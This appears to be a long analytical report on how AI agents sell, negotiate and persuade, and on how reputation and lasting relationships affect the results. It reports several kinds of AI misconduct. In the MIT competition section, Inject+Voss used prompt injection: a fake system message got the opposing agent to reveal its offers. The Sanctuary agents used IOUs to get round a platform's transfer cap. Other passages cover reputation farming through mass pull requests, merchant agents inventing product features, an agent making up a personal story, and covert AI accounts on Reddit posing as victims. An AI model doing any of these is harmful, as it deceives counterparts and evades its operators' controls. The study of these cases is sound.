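A journalist at the Croatian business magazine Lider tested this with an agent called Lelo, which sold jokes and caricatures. *Kako ubiti AI agenta u manje od dva tjedna* ("How to kill an AI agent in less than two weeks", Lider, 2026) reports that Lelo started with 5,000 tokens, then earned 1,050 ($1.05) and spent 6,050 ($6.05) in eleven days. Restarting it would take at least 3,000 tokens, or about $3.

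The journalist's other agent, Kaja, emailed two Slovenian companies offering a design for a video surveillance sign. Neither replied. As its tokens ran low, Kaja sent its creator messages that she found passive-aggressive, including one that translates as "I'm not asking for anything, I'm just counting".

Lider argues that iLands makes its money from people who are emotionally attached to their agents and pay to keep them going. Tang says the company still covers much of the computing cost, so these payments may not produce a profit. Even so, Lelo's most valuable relationship was with the journalist who created it. Customers brought in less than ten cents a day, while reviving Lelo once would cost her $3. PawLogic receives that payment and also controls whether Lelo can answer her.

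### The sales that did happen

The company's home page presents 20 featured agents, some with prices for their work.

| Agent | What it sold | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Kristie Hart | Work to make a client easier to find locally | $105 |
| Miya | Rights to a series of two songs | $100 |
| Arden | A researched history of the Hoosac Tunnel | $25 |
| Colin Grigson | A bassline for someone else's song | $25 |
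| Aria Darklight | A Dungeons & Dragons adventure | $20 |

These five sales add up to $275. If all 77,508 active agents spent tokens at the average rate Tang gave, their computing would cost almost $18,000 a day. The platform must have had other sales, but a company choosing its best examples would presumably have included any much larger ones.

Two of the featured agents got their start with help from well-known people. Pip wrote to the philosopher Henry Shevlin, who replied and paid for a commission. Zack Addy wrote to the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, who shared the letter, and Zack became the first agent with verified dollar earnings in the company's records. Marc Andreessen's attention helped Truth Terminal in a similar way, on a much larger scale. Each agent benefited from an audience that a human had built. This is difficult to repeat, because thoughtful letters from AIs stop being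 a novelty and become spam once people have received dozens of them.

Lelo's one customer was a user named Gabrielle, who paid 250 tokens, about 25 cents, for a caricature of herself and her cats. The two chatted for days before Lelo announced that it was pausing, but it is unclear whether the conversations led to the sale or followed it. Gabrielle had her own iLands agent, which made her a much friendlier buyer than a busy stranger would be.

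### Favours among the agents

The most developed relationships on iLands may be between agents. PawLogic reports that during a three-week trial before the launch, some agents formed a group called Sanctuary, which appointed a spokesperson and pooled tokens to rescue members close to dormancy. When the platform set a daily limit on transfers, Sanctuary began recording IOUs and settling them later.

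These IOUs are almost literally Coleman's credit slips. The platform had limited how many tokens could move in a day, and the agents got around the limit by making promises to one another. A cap on payments is therefore a weaker way to control agents when they can rely on favours.

The evidence comes from PawLogic, which has an interest in making its agents look like a society and says that it scripted none of this. Language models are also trained on many stories about people who share their last coins, so the agents may have imitated Sanctuary more than discovered it. Either way, it would get around the limit, at least until PawLogic deleted the records or banned the IOUs.

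### Kai Gritun and the record of accepted code

An iLands agent that writes to a stranger can offer little evidence of past work. Kai Gritun, an AI agent that approached software developers in February 2026, had a public record of work in open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. A proposed change, called a pull request, becomes part of the program only if the project's maintainers merge it.

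CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026) reports that an AI agent called Kai Gritun emailed Nolan Lawson, a developer at the security company Socket who maintains the PouchDB database. The agent said it was autonomous, offered to contribute and cited "6+ merged PRs on OpenClaw", a popular program for running AI agents. Socket found that the agent's new account had opened about a hundred pull requests within days, and that around twenty projects had accepted its code. The agent also advertised paid help with setting up and maintaining OpenClaw.

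This is a better basis for sales than Yun's appeals, because maintainers had examined the work and a customer could look it up. The maintainers who merged the agent's corrections weren't vouching for it as a paid consultant, but the merged code could still support that offer. Reports on the case haven't identified a person or company behind the agent, so a customer who hired it would be giving an unknown party access to a program that may have access to email and files.

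Socket calls the practice reputation farming and warns that it could enable a supply chain attack, in which someone slips harmful code into a component that many other programs use. A maintainer who has merged several good changes from an account may read the next one less carefully. No harmful code from Kai Gritun has come to light. A newcomer who wants paid work also has honest reasons to build a record, so maintainers can't tell the two motives apart until the account uses the trust it has gained.

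Accepted changes were a useful signal of commitment partly because they took a person a long time to produce. An agent can produce them in bulk, so a buyer can learn little from a total such as six without also knowing how many attempts failed. An agent whose changes maintainers accept a fifth of the time needs an average of 30 attempts to get six merged, which might take it an afternoon when a human volunteer might need months.

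### Debt collectors and promises

Collecting a debt takes more persuasion than selling a caricature, because the borrower has already spent the money and gets nothing new for paying. In *How Good Is AI at Twisting Arms?* (2025), James Choi, Dong Huang, Zhishu Yang and Qi Zhang tested how well AI callers collected overdue consumer loans.

The experiment randomly assigned borrowers to calls from AI or from humans. The study also used regression discontinuity, which compares people just above and just below a cut-off that decides how a company treats them. Borrowers this close to the cut-off should be nearly identical, so a jump in repayment there probably comes from the difference in treatment.

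AI was substantially less effective than human callers by both methods. When humans replaced the AI six days after the missed payment, they closed much but not all of the gap. A year later, borrowers whom the AI had called first had repaid 1% less of the original late payment than those whom humans had called throughout. They were also more likely to miss future payments.

A 1% shortfall on a late payment of $200 is $2. A lender might accept that loss if the AI saved more than $2 in wages per borrower, but the lender would also have to count the later missed payments, which could cost far more.

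The researchers suggest that AI is worse than people at getting borrowers to make promises that feel binding. A borrower who tells a person "I'll pay on Friday" may be embarrassed to break their word, but breaking a promise to a machine lets nobody down. In Coleman's terms, the AI collected fewer usable obligations, so it had less to hand over to the humans who replaced it.

The lasting gap has other possible explanations. Debts tend to become harder to collect with time, so a weak start could reduce later repayment even if promises had no effect. Borrowers may also have learned that a missed payment leads only to a call from a machine, which would explain the later missed payments well. The result applies to the AI callers this lender used, and a system with a more convincing voice and better answers might get stronger promises.

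A lender could directly test whether human callers benefit from promises that borrowers made to an AI. Among borrowers who had promised the AI that they would pay by a certain day, human callers would remind a random half of that promise and ask the other half for payment without mentioning it. If the reminder raised repayment, the promise to the AI would have helped the human caller. Repeating the test with promises made to a human colleague would show whether the weakness lies in promises to machines or in handovers generally. It may lie in handovers, because the research on salesperson-owned loyalty suggests that people often feel bound to an individual rather than to the company.

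Another approach is to involve the human from the start. Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, tried a version of this in customer service, with 647 workers and 680,676 chats. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes how, in August 2024, randomly chosen workers supervised an AI agent's chats while still serving other customers themselves. The company paid them by volume for chats that were suitable for AI, whether they or the AI handled them, so they didn't lose money by letting the AI work.

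Salespeople on commission might need a similar assurance before they let an AI deal with their best customers. Customer service offers little chance to see whether customers become attached to the supervisor, because with more than 1,000 chats per worker, most customers probably never met the same worker twice. A sales version of the study would need returning customers who see the same human name each time.

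### What disclosure does to sales

If people feel less bound by promises to a machine, companies have a reason to hide that a caller is one. The classic evidence is *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), by Xueming Luo, Siliang Tong, Zheng Fang and Zhe Qu. A financial services company had either a chatbot or a human make sales calls to more than 6,200 customers. When customers weren't told they were talking to a chatbot, it sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. Telling them at the start of the call cut purchases by almost 80%.

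Customers who knew they were talking to a chatbot thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic than other customers did, though it was equally capable with both groups. The effect was weaker when the disclosure came later in the call and among customers who had used AI before. The calls were highly structured, which suited the chatbots of the time.

An undisclosed chatbot's sales therefore depend on trust in a person who doesn't exist, and that trust lasts only while customers remain mistaken. This matters more for repeat business than for a single sale. At the experiment's ratio, a hidden chatbot might win ten customers where a disclosed one wins two. If the two informed customers each order monthly for a year, they place 24 orders. The other ten would have to stay for 2.4 months on average to match that, and some might leave as soon as they learned the truth. For one-off purchases,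 hiding the chatbot still brings in five times as many sales, which helps explain why some governments require disclosure.

Customers have gained much more experience with AI since 2019, and the experiment's results suggest that disclosure should hurt sales less as a result. The iLands emails are newer field evidence, but they are much harder to interpret. Many of the agents announced in the subject line that they were AI, and few seem to have sold anything. But they were also strangers offering services that people hadn't asked for, which would sell badly under a human name too. Without a comparison set of emails that hid the AI, nobody can tell how much of the failure was due to disclosure.

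For some products, being an AI is part of the appeal. Shevlin's commission from Pip led to a public debate about AI agency, which a human freelancer could hardly have started in the same way. GOAT's price fell when traders suspected that a person was writing Truth Terminal's posts, the opposite of what happened to the loan company's chatbot. Disclosing that an agent is an AI is likely to deter customers more when they want someone who understands their situation than when they want a song, a drawing or a curiosity.

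### Which sales need a lasting relationship

A sale can be a single transaction if the buyer can judge the product immediately and needs nothing from the seller afterwards. Whoever bought Colin Grigson's bassline, for example, could listen to it. In other sales, the buyer is at risk for longer.

| Sale | Can the buyer judge it at once? | What has to continue |
|---|---|---|
| Caricature, song or bassline | Mostly | Nothing |
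| Fact check or historical research | Only by checking the sources | Willingness to correct mistakes |
| Setting up and maintaining software | Partly | Repairs and safe use of the access |
| Loan repayment | No, from the lender's side | Months or years of payments |
| Investment in a startup | No | Years of dealing with the founders |

Research is an awkward case, because it looks like a single transaction but the buyer often can't see whether the seller has done it properly. The prospect of more work gives the seller a reason to be honest. If each order earns a profit of π, and after every order there is a chance r that the customer comes back, the expected profit from future orders is:

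π × r / (1 − r)

An agent that earns $10 per order and could save $5 of computing by inventing its sources gains more from honesty only if r, the chance of another order from the same customer, is above one third. If there is also a 50% chance that the agent will be dormant before each next order, the customer's own chance of returning must be above two thirds.

So the token budget that makes iLands agents look for work also gives them less reason to protect a reputation. Today's agents may not reason this way, but PawLogic plans to train models on outcomes such as whether anyone paid, and training on quick payments would favour agents that act as if they did. A public record like Kai Gritun's can give an agent more reason to protect its reputation, because cheating one customer would put off others, provided the agent can't start again under a new name.

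Who keeps the relationship hardly matters in the single transactions, because there is little relationship to keep. A musician who liked the bassline can buy the next one from any agent that plays as well. The principal has more at stake in maintenance, lending and investment, where customers or borrowers must keep trusting someone after the first agreement. Lyzr left the final conversations with investors to its founders, who would still be there after the agent was gone. The debt experiment suggests also involving a human early, before the borrower makes the first promise.

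## AI agents that negotiate

An agent that negotiates has to agree on a price with the other side, whereas one selling a caricature for 25 cents can set the price itself and wait for a buyer. The negotiated price depends partly on what each side believes about the other, and if they expect to meet again, those beliefs affect the next deal too. Walmart and other large companies already use software to bargain with their suppliers, so a good or fearsome reputation could be worth a lot to whoever has it.

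### How reputation changes the terms

A party known to keep its word gets better terms because it is less risky to deal with. Suppose a supplier needs to receive $100,000 on average for an order. If it thinks there is a 10% chance that the buyer won't pay, it has to charge about $111,000. If the buyer's record lowers that chance to 2%, the supplier can charge about $102,000. The buyer saves about $9,000 on every order, so it has a reason to keep paying unless it would gain more from cheating once than from all the future discounts.

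A reputation for toughness makes the other side give in sooner. In the standard model, which the economists Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul published in 2000, two parties each demand the larger share and wait. Either of them may be a stubborn type that never gives in, and neither can see which type the other is, so flexible parties pretend to be stubborn for a while. A party's reputation is the probability that it is stubborn. Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser (2026), in *Reputational Spillovers*, restate the model's formula for the chance that the party with the weaker reputation gives in immediately:

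chance of giving in at once = 1 − (weaker reputation / stronger reputation)

Suppose a deal is worth $100, and whoever holds out gets $60 while the other side gets $40. If the buyer's reputation for toughness is 20% and the supplier's is 10%, the supplier gives in at once half of the time. A flexible buyer then expects $50 and a flexible supplier $40. If both reputations were 10%, each would expect $40, because the other $20 would be lost to delay. Doubling its reputation therefore gains the buyer $10.

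This advantage can disappear when one party has the same reputation in several negotiations. Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser model a central player who bargains with two opponents at once, each of whom sees what happens in the other dispute. Conceding to one shows both that she is flexible. If one of the opponents has the strongest reputation of the three, she never does better than she would in two separate negotiations, and she can do worse. Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser give the examples of governments with several creditors and firms with several unions. A program that bargains with thousands of suppliers under the same instructions could have the same problem on a much larger scale if suppliers find out what it concedes to others.

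A reputation affects a negotiation only if the other side remembers it. *Conditional Recall* (2025) gives the example of a carpet seller who holds out for a high price, and points out that reputation "doesn't work on the forgetful". An AI agent that starts each session with an empty memory is not influenced by a supplier's history of holding out, and has no reason to give better terms to a supplier that kept its promises.

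### The MIT negotiation competition

Vaccaro, Aral, Curhan and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, invited people from dozens of countries to write instructions for AI negotiators, then had the agents bargain with one another. Walsh reports in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that entrants could practise on the sale of a used lamp and revise their prompts before submitting them. In the February 2025 tournament, agents bargained over the price of a chair, a rental contract and the terms of a job. Bargaining over the chair's price only divides a fixed sum, but when a contract covers several issues, both sides can gain by trading things they value differently.

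The final count was more than 180,000 negotiations. An early version of the paper reported about 120,000, with 253 participants. All the agents ran on the same model, so the differences between them came from what people had written.

| Agent | Instructions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Art of the Deal | Use ruthless tactics and care only about winning | Other agents often walked away, and it struggled to claim value |
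| Therapist 2.0 | Build rapport, then use everything learned to get the best deal | Did well at reaching deals, at claiming value and in its counterparts' ratings |
| NegoMate | Work through goals, limits and the other side's priorities before making offers | Won overall, with agreement in 81% of its negotiations |
| Inject+Voss | Trick the other agent into revealing its offers | Claimed the most value, but ranked in the bottom 4% for counterparts' ratings |

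Inject+Voss used prompt injection, which people also tried on Truth Terminal's wallet. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) explains that Inject+Voss sent the other agent a message that looked like a system instruction. It asked the agent to list three offers, from its opening one to its final one, and promised that the answers would stay hidden. Inject+Voss then rejected anything worse than what the other agent had revealed. Inject+Voss's creator reported working for a company that sells AI negotiation to large corporations.

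To study style, the researchers had GPT-4.5 score every prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance, and one researcher independently rated a subset as a check. Warm agents reached more deals and did better on the main measures overall. Dominant agents earned more points when they reached a deal, but they and their counterparts created less value together. Because warmth and dominance were scored separately, an agent could be high on both, as Therapist 2.0 was.

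These are correlations, since nobody assigned warmth to entrants at random. People who know how to write a warm prompt may also know more about negotiating. Curhan told Walsh that warmth may matter less when one party has very poor alternatives, because that party may keep negotiating however badly the other treats it. Many of Walmart's small suppliers are probably in that position.

### What the counterparts' ratings measure

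The competition also scored agents on subjective value, meaning how the other side felt about the negotiation afterwards. Curhan, Hillary Anger Elfenbein and Heng Xu published a questionnaire for this in 2006. It has 16 questions, four on each of these subjects:

- **The outcome:** whether the person is satisfied with the terms.
- **The self:** whether they lost face or acted against their principles.
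- **The process:** whether the other side listened and was fair.
- **The relationship:** whether they trust the other side and have a good basis for dealing with it again.

The questions about the relationship come close to measuring how much social capital the negotiation produced. Research on humans suggests that the answers predict later outcomes. Curhan, Elfenbein and Gavin Kilduff (2009), in *Getting Off on the Right Foot*, surveyed people who had negotiated job offers. A year later, those who had felt better about the negotiation were more satisfied with their jobs and pay and less inclined to leave. The economic terms they had won had no apparent effect on any of these outcomes.

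Curhan, Elfenbein and Eisenkraft (2010), in *The Objective Value of Subjective Value*, had people negotiate twice. Negotiators who felt better after the first round earned more in the second, both individually and jointly with their counterpart, even after the researchers controlled for first-round earnings. They were also more willing to negotiate with the same person again. This is good evidence that feelings carry over between deals, but weaker evidence that negotiators gain by pleasing a counterpart, because the extra earnings went partly to the person who had felt pleased.

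It is less clear what the ratings predict when both sides are AI agents. Each negotiation in the competition was a single encounter, so no agent that fell for Inject+Voss's trick had a chance to refuse to deal with it again. Vaccaro and colleagues say that memory might amplify or change the benefits of warmth. A low rating doesn't hurt an agent in later deals if the next agent it meets has never seen it.

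### Project Deal: Claude agents trading for employees

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents bargained over people's real belongings. The company recruited 69 of its employees and gave each a $100 budget. In December 2025, Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then spent a week posting offers and haggling on the company's Slack, without asking the employees to approve anything.

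Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead. Participants honored the deals from only one of the all-Opus markets, where the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. They brought in the goods afterwards and swapped them.

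In the mixed markets, participants with Opus completed about two more deals each than those with Haiku. Across all four markets, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought it for $2.45 less. The average price was about $20, so people with Haiku, the weaker model, lost roughly an eighth of the price. In one case, Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38, and Opus sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65.

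The participants didn't seem to notice the difference. They rated the fairness of the Opus deals 4.05 and the Haiku deals 4.06 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. Chance could easily produce that split, but 28 people are too few to rule out that some could tell.

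A weak agent won't get a bad reputation from its own users if they can't tell that it bargains badly. To tell, they would have to see how other agents did with the same goods. Anthropic could make that comparison because it ran four markets. A company that buys negotiation software could make a similar one by sending comparable contracts to two products.

Instructions mattered less in Project Deal than in the MIT competition. Agents whose owners asked them to bargain hard didn't sell significantly more often, and didn't get significantly better prices once Anthropic accounted for the higher prices those owners had asked for. The two results are compatible because all agents in the competition shared a model and entrants spent time refining their prompts, whereas in Project Deal the models differed and the instructions came from a short interview.

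Anthropic does not report whether one deal affected another, and the study's design was unlikely to show it. The four markets ran at the same time. In the one that counted, the 186 deals involved at most 186 of the 2,346 possible pairs of agents, and few pairs can have traded often enough to build trust.

Some people worried about their own reputations, not their agents'. Each agent appeared under its employee's name, and one participant, Mark, told Claude that with coworkers "it's important to be thought of as nice and not a haggler". Another employee's agent made up a story about moving into a new place while arranging a day out with a colleague's dog. A coworker who believed the story would have been misled about the employee rather than about Claude.

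### Software that bargains with suppliers

Walmart has more than 100,000 suppliers, too many for people to negotiate with each one. According to Harvard Business Review's *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations*, about 20% had signed standard terms, often without negotiation. Walmart had a chatbot negotiate some of these small contracts. The chatbot came from Pactum, a company that automates negotiations for large corporations. Pactum's co-founder Martin Rand got the idea while studying negotiation at Harvard (Fortune, 2021).

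The pilot covered things Walmart uses rather than sells, such as shopping carts and fleet services. According to the Harvard Business Review article, as quoted by the trade conference ProcureCon Supply Chain, the chatbot reached agreement with 64% of the 100 suppliers invited, against a target of 20%, and took 11 days on average. Walmart saved 1.5% and got an average of 35 more days to pay. For a supplier with $100,000 of sales, that means $1,500 less revenue and, if it borrows at 6% to cover the wait, about $575 in interest.

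Nearly three in four Walmart suppliers preferred negotiating with the chatbot to negotiating with a human, according to an April 2023 Bloomberg report cited in PYMNTS's *Walmart Reportedly Finds 75% of Vendors Prefer Negotiating With Chatbot*.

These figures come from the buyer rather than Pactum, but they aren't independent. Michael DeWitt, who co-wrote the Harvard Business Review article, was a Walmart executive, and the preference figure is Walmart's own finding. A small supplier has a reason to tell its largest customer that it likes the new system. But the preference may well be sincere, because many of these suppliers would otherwise have been given a standard contract and had nobody to discuss it with.

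Suppliers elsewhere have been less enthusiastic. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Procurement in the Age of Automation* reports that they want to compete on more than price, and that newcomers often suspect a buyer of using automated negotiation only to frighten its existing suppliers into cutting prices. A friendlier chatbot wouldn't remove that suspicion, because it is about the buyer's intentions.

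MIT CTL's *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* reports that an AI system at the shipping company Maersk got better prices after more rounds with the same supplier, though a human expert approved the final agreement. Of the commercial evidence, this comes closest to showing a relationship that brings better results over time. But the system may simply have learned how low each supplier would go, which it could do without the supplier forming any opinion of it.

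*E-Commerce Bench*, a test in which agents run a simulated business for a year, shows how an agent can learn from past deals. Each simulated supplier has a fixed lowest price it will accept, which can't be higher than the best price the agent has won so far. The agent should therefore open the next round at or below that price. The test doesn't remind agents of past deals, so an agent that keeps no price history has to start again (*E-Commerce Bench*, 2026). The method can fail against a dishonest supplier that has inflated its lowest price.

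### What happens when agents remember past conduct

*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct experiment on repeated bargaining. Five AI agents, representing organisations such as a company and a funding ministry, negotiated 20 different projects in a row. Each project had five issues with four options each, making 1,024 possible deals. A deal needed four of the five votes to pass. One agent wanted every negotiation to fail and had to hide this behind plausible objections. Every project had at least one deal acceptable to all of the other four, so they could always have outvoted it.

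After each game, every agent rated the others. The researchers compared three ways of doing this, two of which updated trust like this:

new trust = 0.7 × old trust + 0.3 × rating for the latest game

Trust scores started at 0.5. An agent rated 0.1 every time would fall to 0.38 after one game and to about 0.17 after five. Only these scores carried over between games, since the agents had no access to earlier conversations.

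The agents were good at spotting the saboteur. In the main setting, by the fifth game, the honest agents trusted it least in 82.5% to 100% of their assessments, depending on the model and the method. But knowing this didn't significantly increase the number of deals unless the researchers also told the agents how to use the scores. Grok-4.1-Fast benefited most, in games with one hard bargainer among the honest parties. These are its results when agents chose their own criteria for the ratings:

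| What the agents received | Games ending in agreement |
|---|---|
| No trust scores | 45.5% |
| Trust scores without guidance | 45.0% |
| Guidance, but the same score for everyone | 49.0% |
| Guidance and random scores | 55.5% |
| Guidance and scores based on past conduct | 68.5% |

When Sarker and colleagues gave guided agents the scores that unguided agents had produced, agreement still reached 61.5%. The unguided agents therefore had most of the information they needed, but their reasoning shows that they made poor use of it. One noted that it trusted the agent making a proposal but rejected the deal because it was too early to settle.

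Gemini-2.5-Flash was generally better at identifying the saboteur but gained less, at most 16 points. DeepSeek-V4-Flash already reached agreement 94.5% of the time without any scores, which left little to improve. More capable negotiators may therefore need reputation less in games like these. The experiment measured whether the group could agree, not whether a trusted party gets a better price.

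Experiments on markets and cooperation also find that language models use reputation poorly. In one, AI experts sold services for 16 rounds to AI customers who couldn't judge which services they needed. Repeated dealings didn't make the experts much more honest, because the customers didn't punish dishonesty (*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, 2026). *CoopEval* (2026) found that models cooperated less with agents that had cooperated in the last round than with agents that had no history.

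Sellers can be just as unresponsive. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), AI merchants under competitive pressure made up product features in 63% to 80% of the listings they wrote, despite an instruction to be honest. Lowering a merchant's rating when customers complained sharply reduced these fabrications, but only when a note after each drop prompted the merchant to reconsider its behavior. Explaining the rating rule in the prompt didn't produce the same self-correction.

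A human trader who loses customers after lying usually doesn't need to be told to protect their reputation. Companies that want their agents to protect a good reputation, or to reward someone else's, will have to tell them so and check that the instructions work.

### Whether the belief attaches to the agent, the model or the principal

A supplier that has dealt with Walmart's chatbot for three years might credit Walmart, the chatbot or the model inside it. Walmart is the obvious one to credit for reliability, because it pays the invoices and a supplier that is paid late will blame the company named on the contract.

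A reputation for toughness is harder to assign to either the company or the model. If Walmart sets the highest price it will pay, every agent it uses will stop there, and suppliers will learn that Walmart doesn't go higher. If Walmart leaves the price to the agent, the toughness depends partly on the model. In Project Deal, a seller who knew that a buyer's agent was Haiku could have held out for more. Sellers represented by Opus got an average of $24.18 when the buyer's agent was Haiku and $18.63 when it was Opus, though the goods in the two groups weren't identical.

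A reputation that belongs to the model can also spread between companies. Pactum's customers include Walmart and the electrical distributor Wesco, so a supplier to both might notice that the same tactics work on both. Each company would then be affected by concessions the software made for the other, much like the central player in Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser's model.

The experiments show that language models readily attach beliefs to a name. In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (2026), five agents played 50 rounds of Avalon, a game of hidden traitors, and described one another after each round. They called Charlie "subtle" 38 times, but the reputations were less distinct than that count suggests, because they also called Diana subtle 35 times and Bob 28 times. They called Bob "straightforward" 27 times, so their description of him perhaps depended on which side he was on.

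The model behind an agent's name also affects how often others identify it as a saboteur. Sarker and colleagues found that honest agents identified a Gemini saboteur in 96.6% to 98.8% of assessments and a Grok saboteur in 89.2% to 96.0%. To test whether agents distrust the name or the model, researchers would have to change the model behind a name halfway through and check whether agents still vote according to the old score. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) separates the effects of model strength, provider and prompt in supply-chain bargaining, and its design could be extended to repeated deals between named companies.

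### A lasting agent or a principal with a record

For most of these tasks, a principal with a good record seems to be enough. Suppliers care whether Walmart pays, and Mark's coworkers care whether he is nice to deal with. In Sarker and colleagues' experiment, all the agents remembered about one another was a short list of numbers. A principal could have given that list to a new agent before the next game, and it would have known everything the old one did.

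The other side needs a lasting name to attach its beliefs to, but the name can be the principal's. Using the principal's name also makes the reputation more credible, because a company with contracts and assets has more to lose by breaking its word than an agent that can start again under another name. Registries of past conduct could partly serve the same purpose for agents with no well-known principal.

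A lasting identity is most likely to help an agent when the other party is human and the deal depends on rapport. Research on subjective value suggests that people carry their feelings about one negotiation into the next, and those feelings may be about a particular negotiator, just as customers have feelings about a particular salesperson.

A company can also lose its toughness in negotiations when it replaces the model behind its agent, even if the company keeps its own name. If the new model gives in more easily, suppliers will find out within a few deals, and by Abreu and Gul's logic the company's old reputation is then worth nothing. Fixed, written price limits would protect that reputation better than a persona.

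## AI agents that campaign and persuade

Unlike a negotiating agent, which can offer a better price, a campaigning agent usually has nothing to trade, so it has to change people's minds or persuade them to act. It can do this in a single conversation with a stranger, through an account with an established following, or through regular contact with officials and other decision-makers. A single conversation takes skill but no social capital, because it can work even if the person has never met the agent before and doesn't remember it afterwards.

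Researchers have tested single conversations in large randomized experiments. The evidence on accounts is limited to individual cases, and the best measurements of the value of access to officials come from studies of human lobbyists.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, people recruited online rated a British policy from 0 to 100, chatted about it for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers randomly assigned them to an AI or a human persuader and didn't reveal which. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

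The human persuaders included ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, world championship debaters and professional canvassers. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The experts could prepare in advance and competed for £1,000 bonuses. Some debaters then got a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at key moments.

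| Human persuaders | AI's lead on the 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| World championship debaters | 6.0 points |
| Debaters after coaching | 4.1 points |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 points |

The canvassers did change people's minds, by 6.9 points compared with the control group. The AI just changed them nearly twice as much.

The fourth experiment used real money. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023, and compared them with Claude Opus 4.6. Each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity. People who had talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average than the control group, and people who had talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more.

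That makes the AI more than three times as effective, but the ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The gap of 14.7 pence is more certain, with a 95% confidence interval from 11.3 to 18.1. Giving away part of a pound that a researcher has just handed over is also easier than giving one's own money. AppcoUK's 22,583 donors had given about £36 each, and the skills that win gifts of that size may not show in a ten-minute text chat about a pound.

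Claude Opus 4.6 was also one of the agents in the AI Village's 2026 campaign, which raised $510. Those agents had to find their own audience, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues paid people to take part. The comparison is loose, but it suggests that the AI Village agents had more trouble getting people to listen than persuading those who did.

### Whether people were persuaded by facts or by trust

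The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it gave. It wrote 294 words per message and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Once they accounted for the number of claims, the remaining difference between AI and humans was too small to distinguish from zero.

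The restriction changed both length and speed, so it's unclear which mattered more. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and participants could barely tell when a persuader was making things up.

Rapport explains less of the AI's persuasiveness than its arguments do. Participants found the AI more empathetic and enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers, but humans who relied on stories, shared values or careful listening were no more persuasive than humans who relied on facts. Slowing the AI down also lowered its ratings for strong arguments nearly twice as much as its ratings for making people feel understood.

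Participants had no history with the AI and no reason to expect to meet it again, so any trust it earned had to come from one short chat. The researchers contacted them again in September 2026, and 2,782 people rated the policies a second time, mostly about ten months after the first. Among these people, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

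People from the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months after their conversation. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it they donated. Nobody made a new appeal, so the result doesn't show whether people would respond better to a persuader they had already met. To test that, the researchers would have needed to send some people the same persuader again and others a new one.

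A charity that used this AI to talk to 1,000 similar people could expect about £213 in extra gifts, compared with £66 if it used the canvassers. It would lose almost nothing by later switching to an equally persuasive model, because the AI has no relationship with donors to hand over. But any rival charity could use the same model. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that when both sides have access to the best systems, influence may shift to the companies that supply them, since those companies can decide which positions their models argue for.

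AI did worse than humans at collecting debts, but this doesn't really conflict with the donation result, because a donor who gives on the spot has no promise to keep later. Hackenburg and colleagues also caution that all their persuaders were strangers to the people they talked to. An AI that is more persuasive than a canvasser might still be less persuasive than a friend or family doctor, whom the person already trusts.

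### The secret accounts on r/changemyview

On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a comment changes their mind, they award its writer a symbol called a delta. Commenters can therefore build a reputation for persuasion, the skill that Hackenburg and colleagues measured.

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on the forum without telling its members. From November 2024 to March 2025, they posted AI-written comments from dozens of accounts after humans had reviewed them, according to Willison (2025). The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that the accounts posted 1,783 comments and earned 137 deltas, or one for every 13 comments. The accounts collected more than 10,000 karma, between five and six points per comment. They got much further than o1 had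 when Reddit suspended it.

Some of the accounts also claimed personal experience of the subject under discussion. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) lists accounts posing as a rape victim, a trauma counselor specializing in abuse, and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. An account with no track record can get a respectful hearing this way, because readers trust it as they would a real survivor or counselor.

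The deltas are good evidence that individual comments persuaded people, but weaker evidence that the accounts had lasting influence, since each delta came from one person in one discussion. To show that an account's reputation mattered, the researchers would have needed to post similar comments from new accounts and from accounts with many deltas, then compare the results. The karma was spread over dozens of accounts, so few of them can have become well known.

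### What was left after the forum found out

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment only after it was over. The forum bans undisclosed AI content, and the moderators said they would have refused permission if asked. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025), the moderators wrote that people don't come to the forum "to discuss their views with AI or to be experimented upon".

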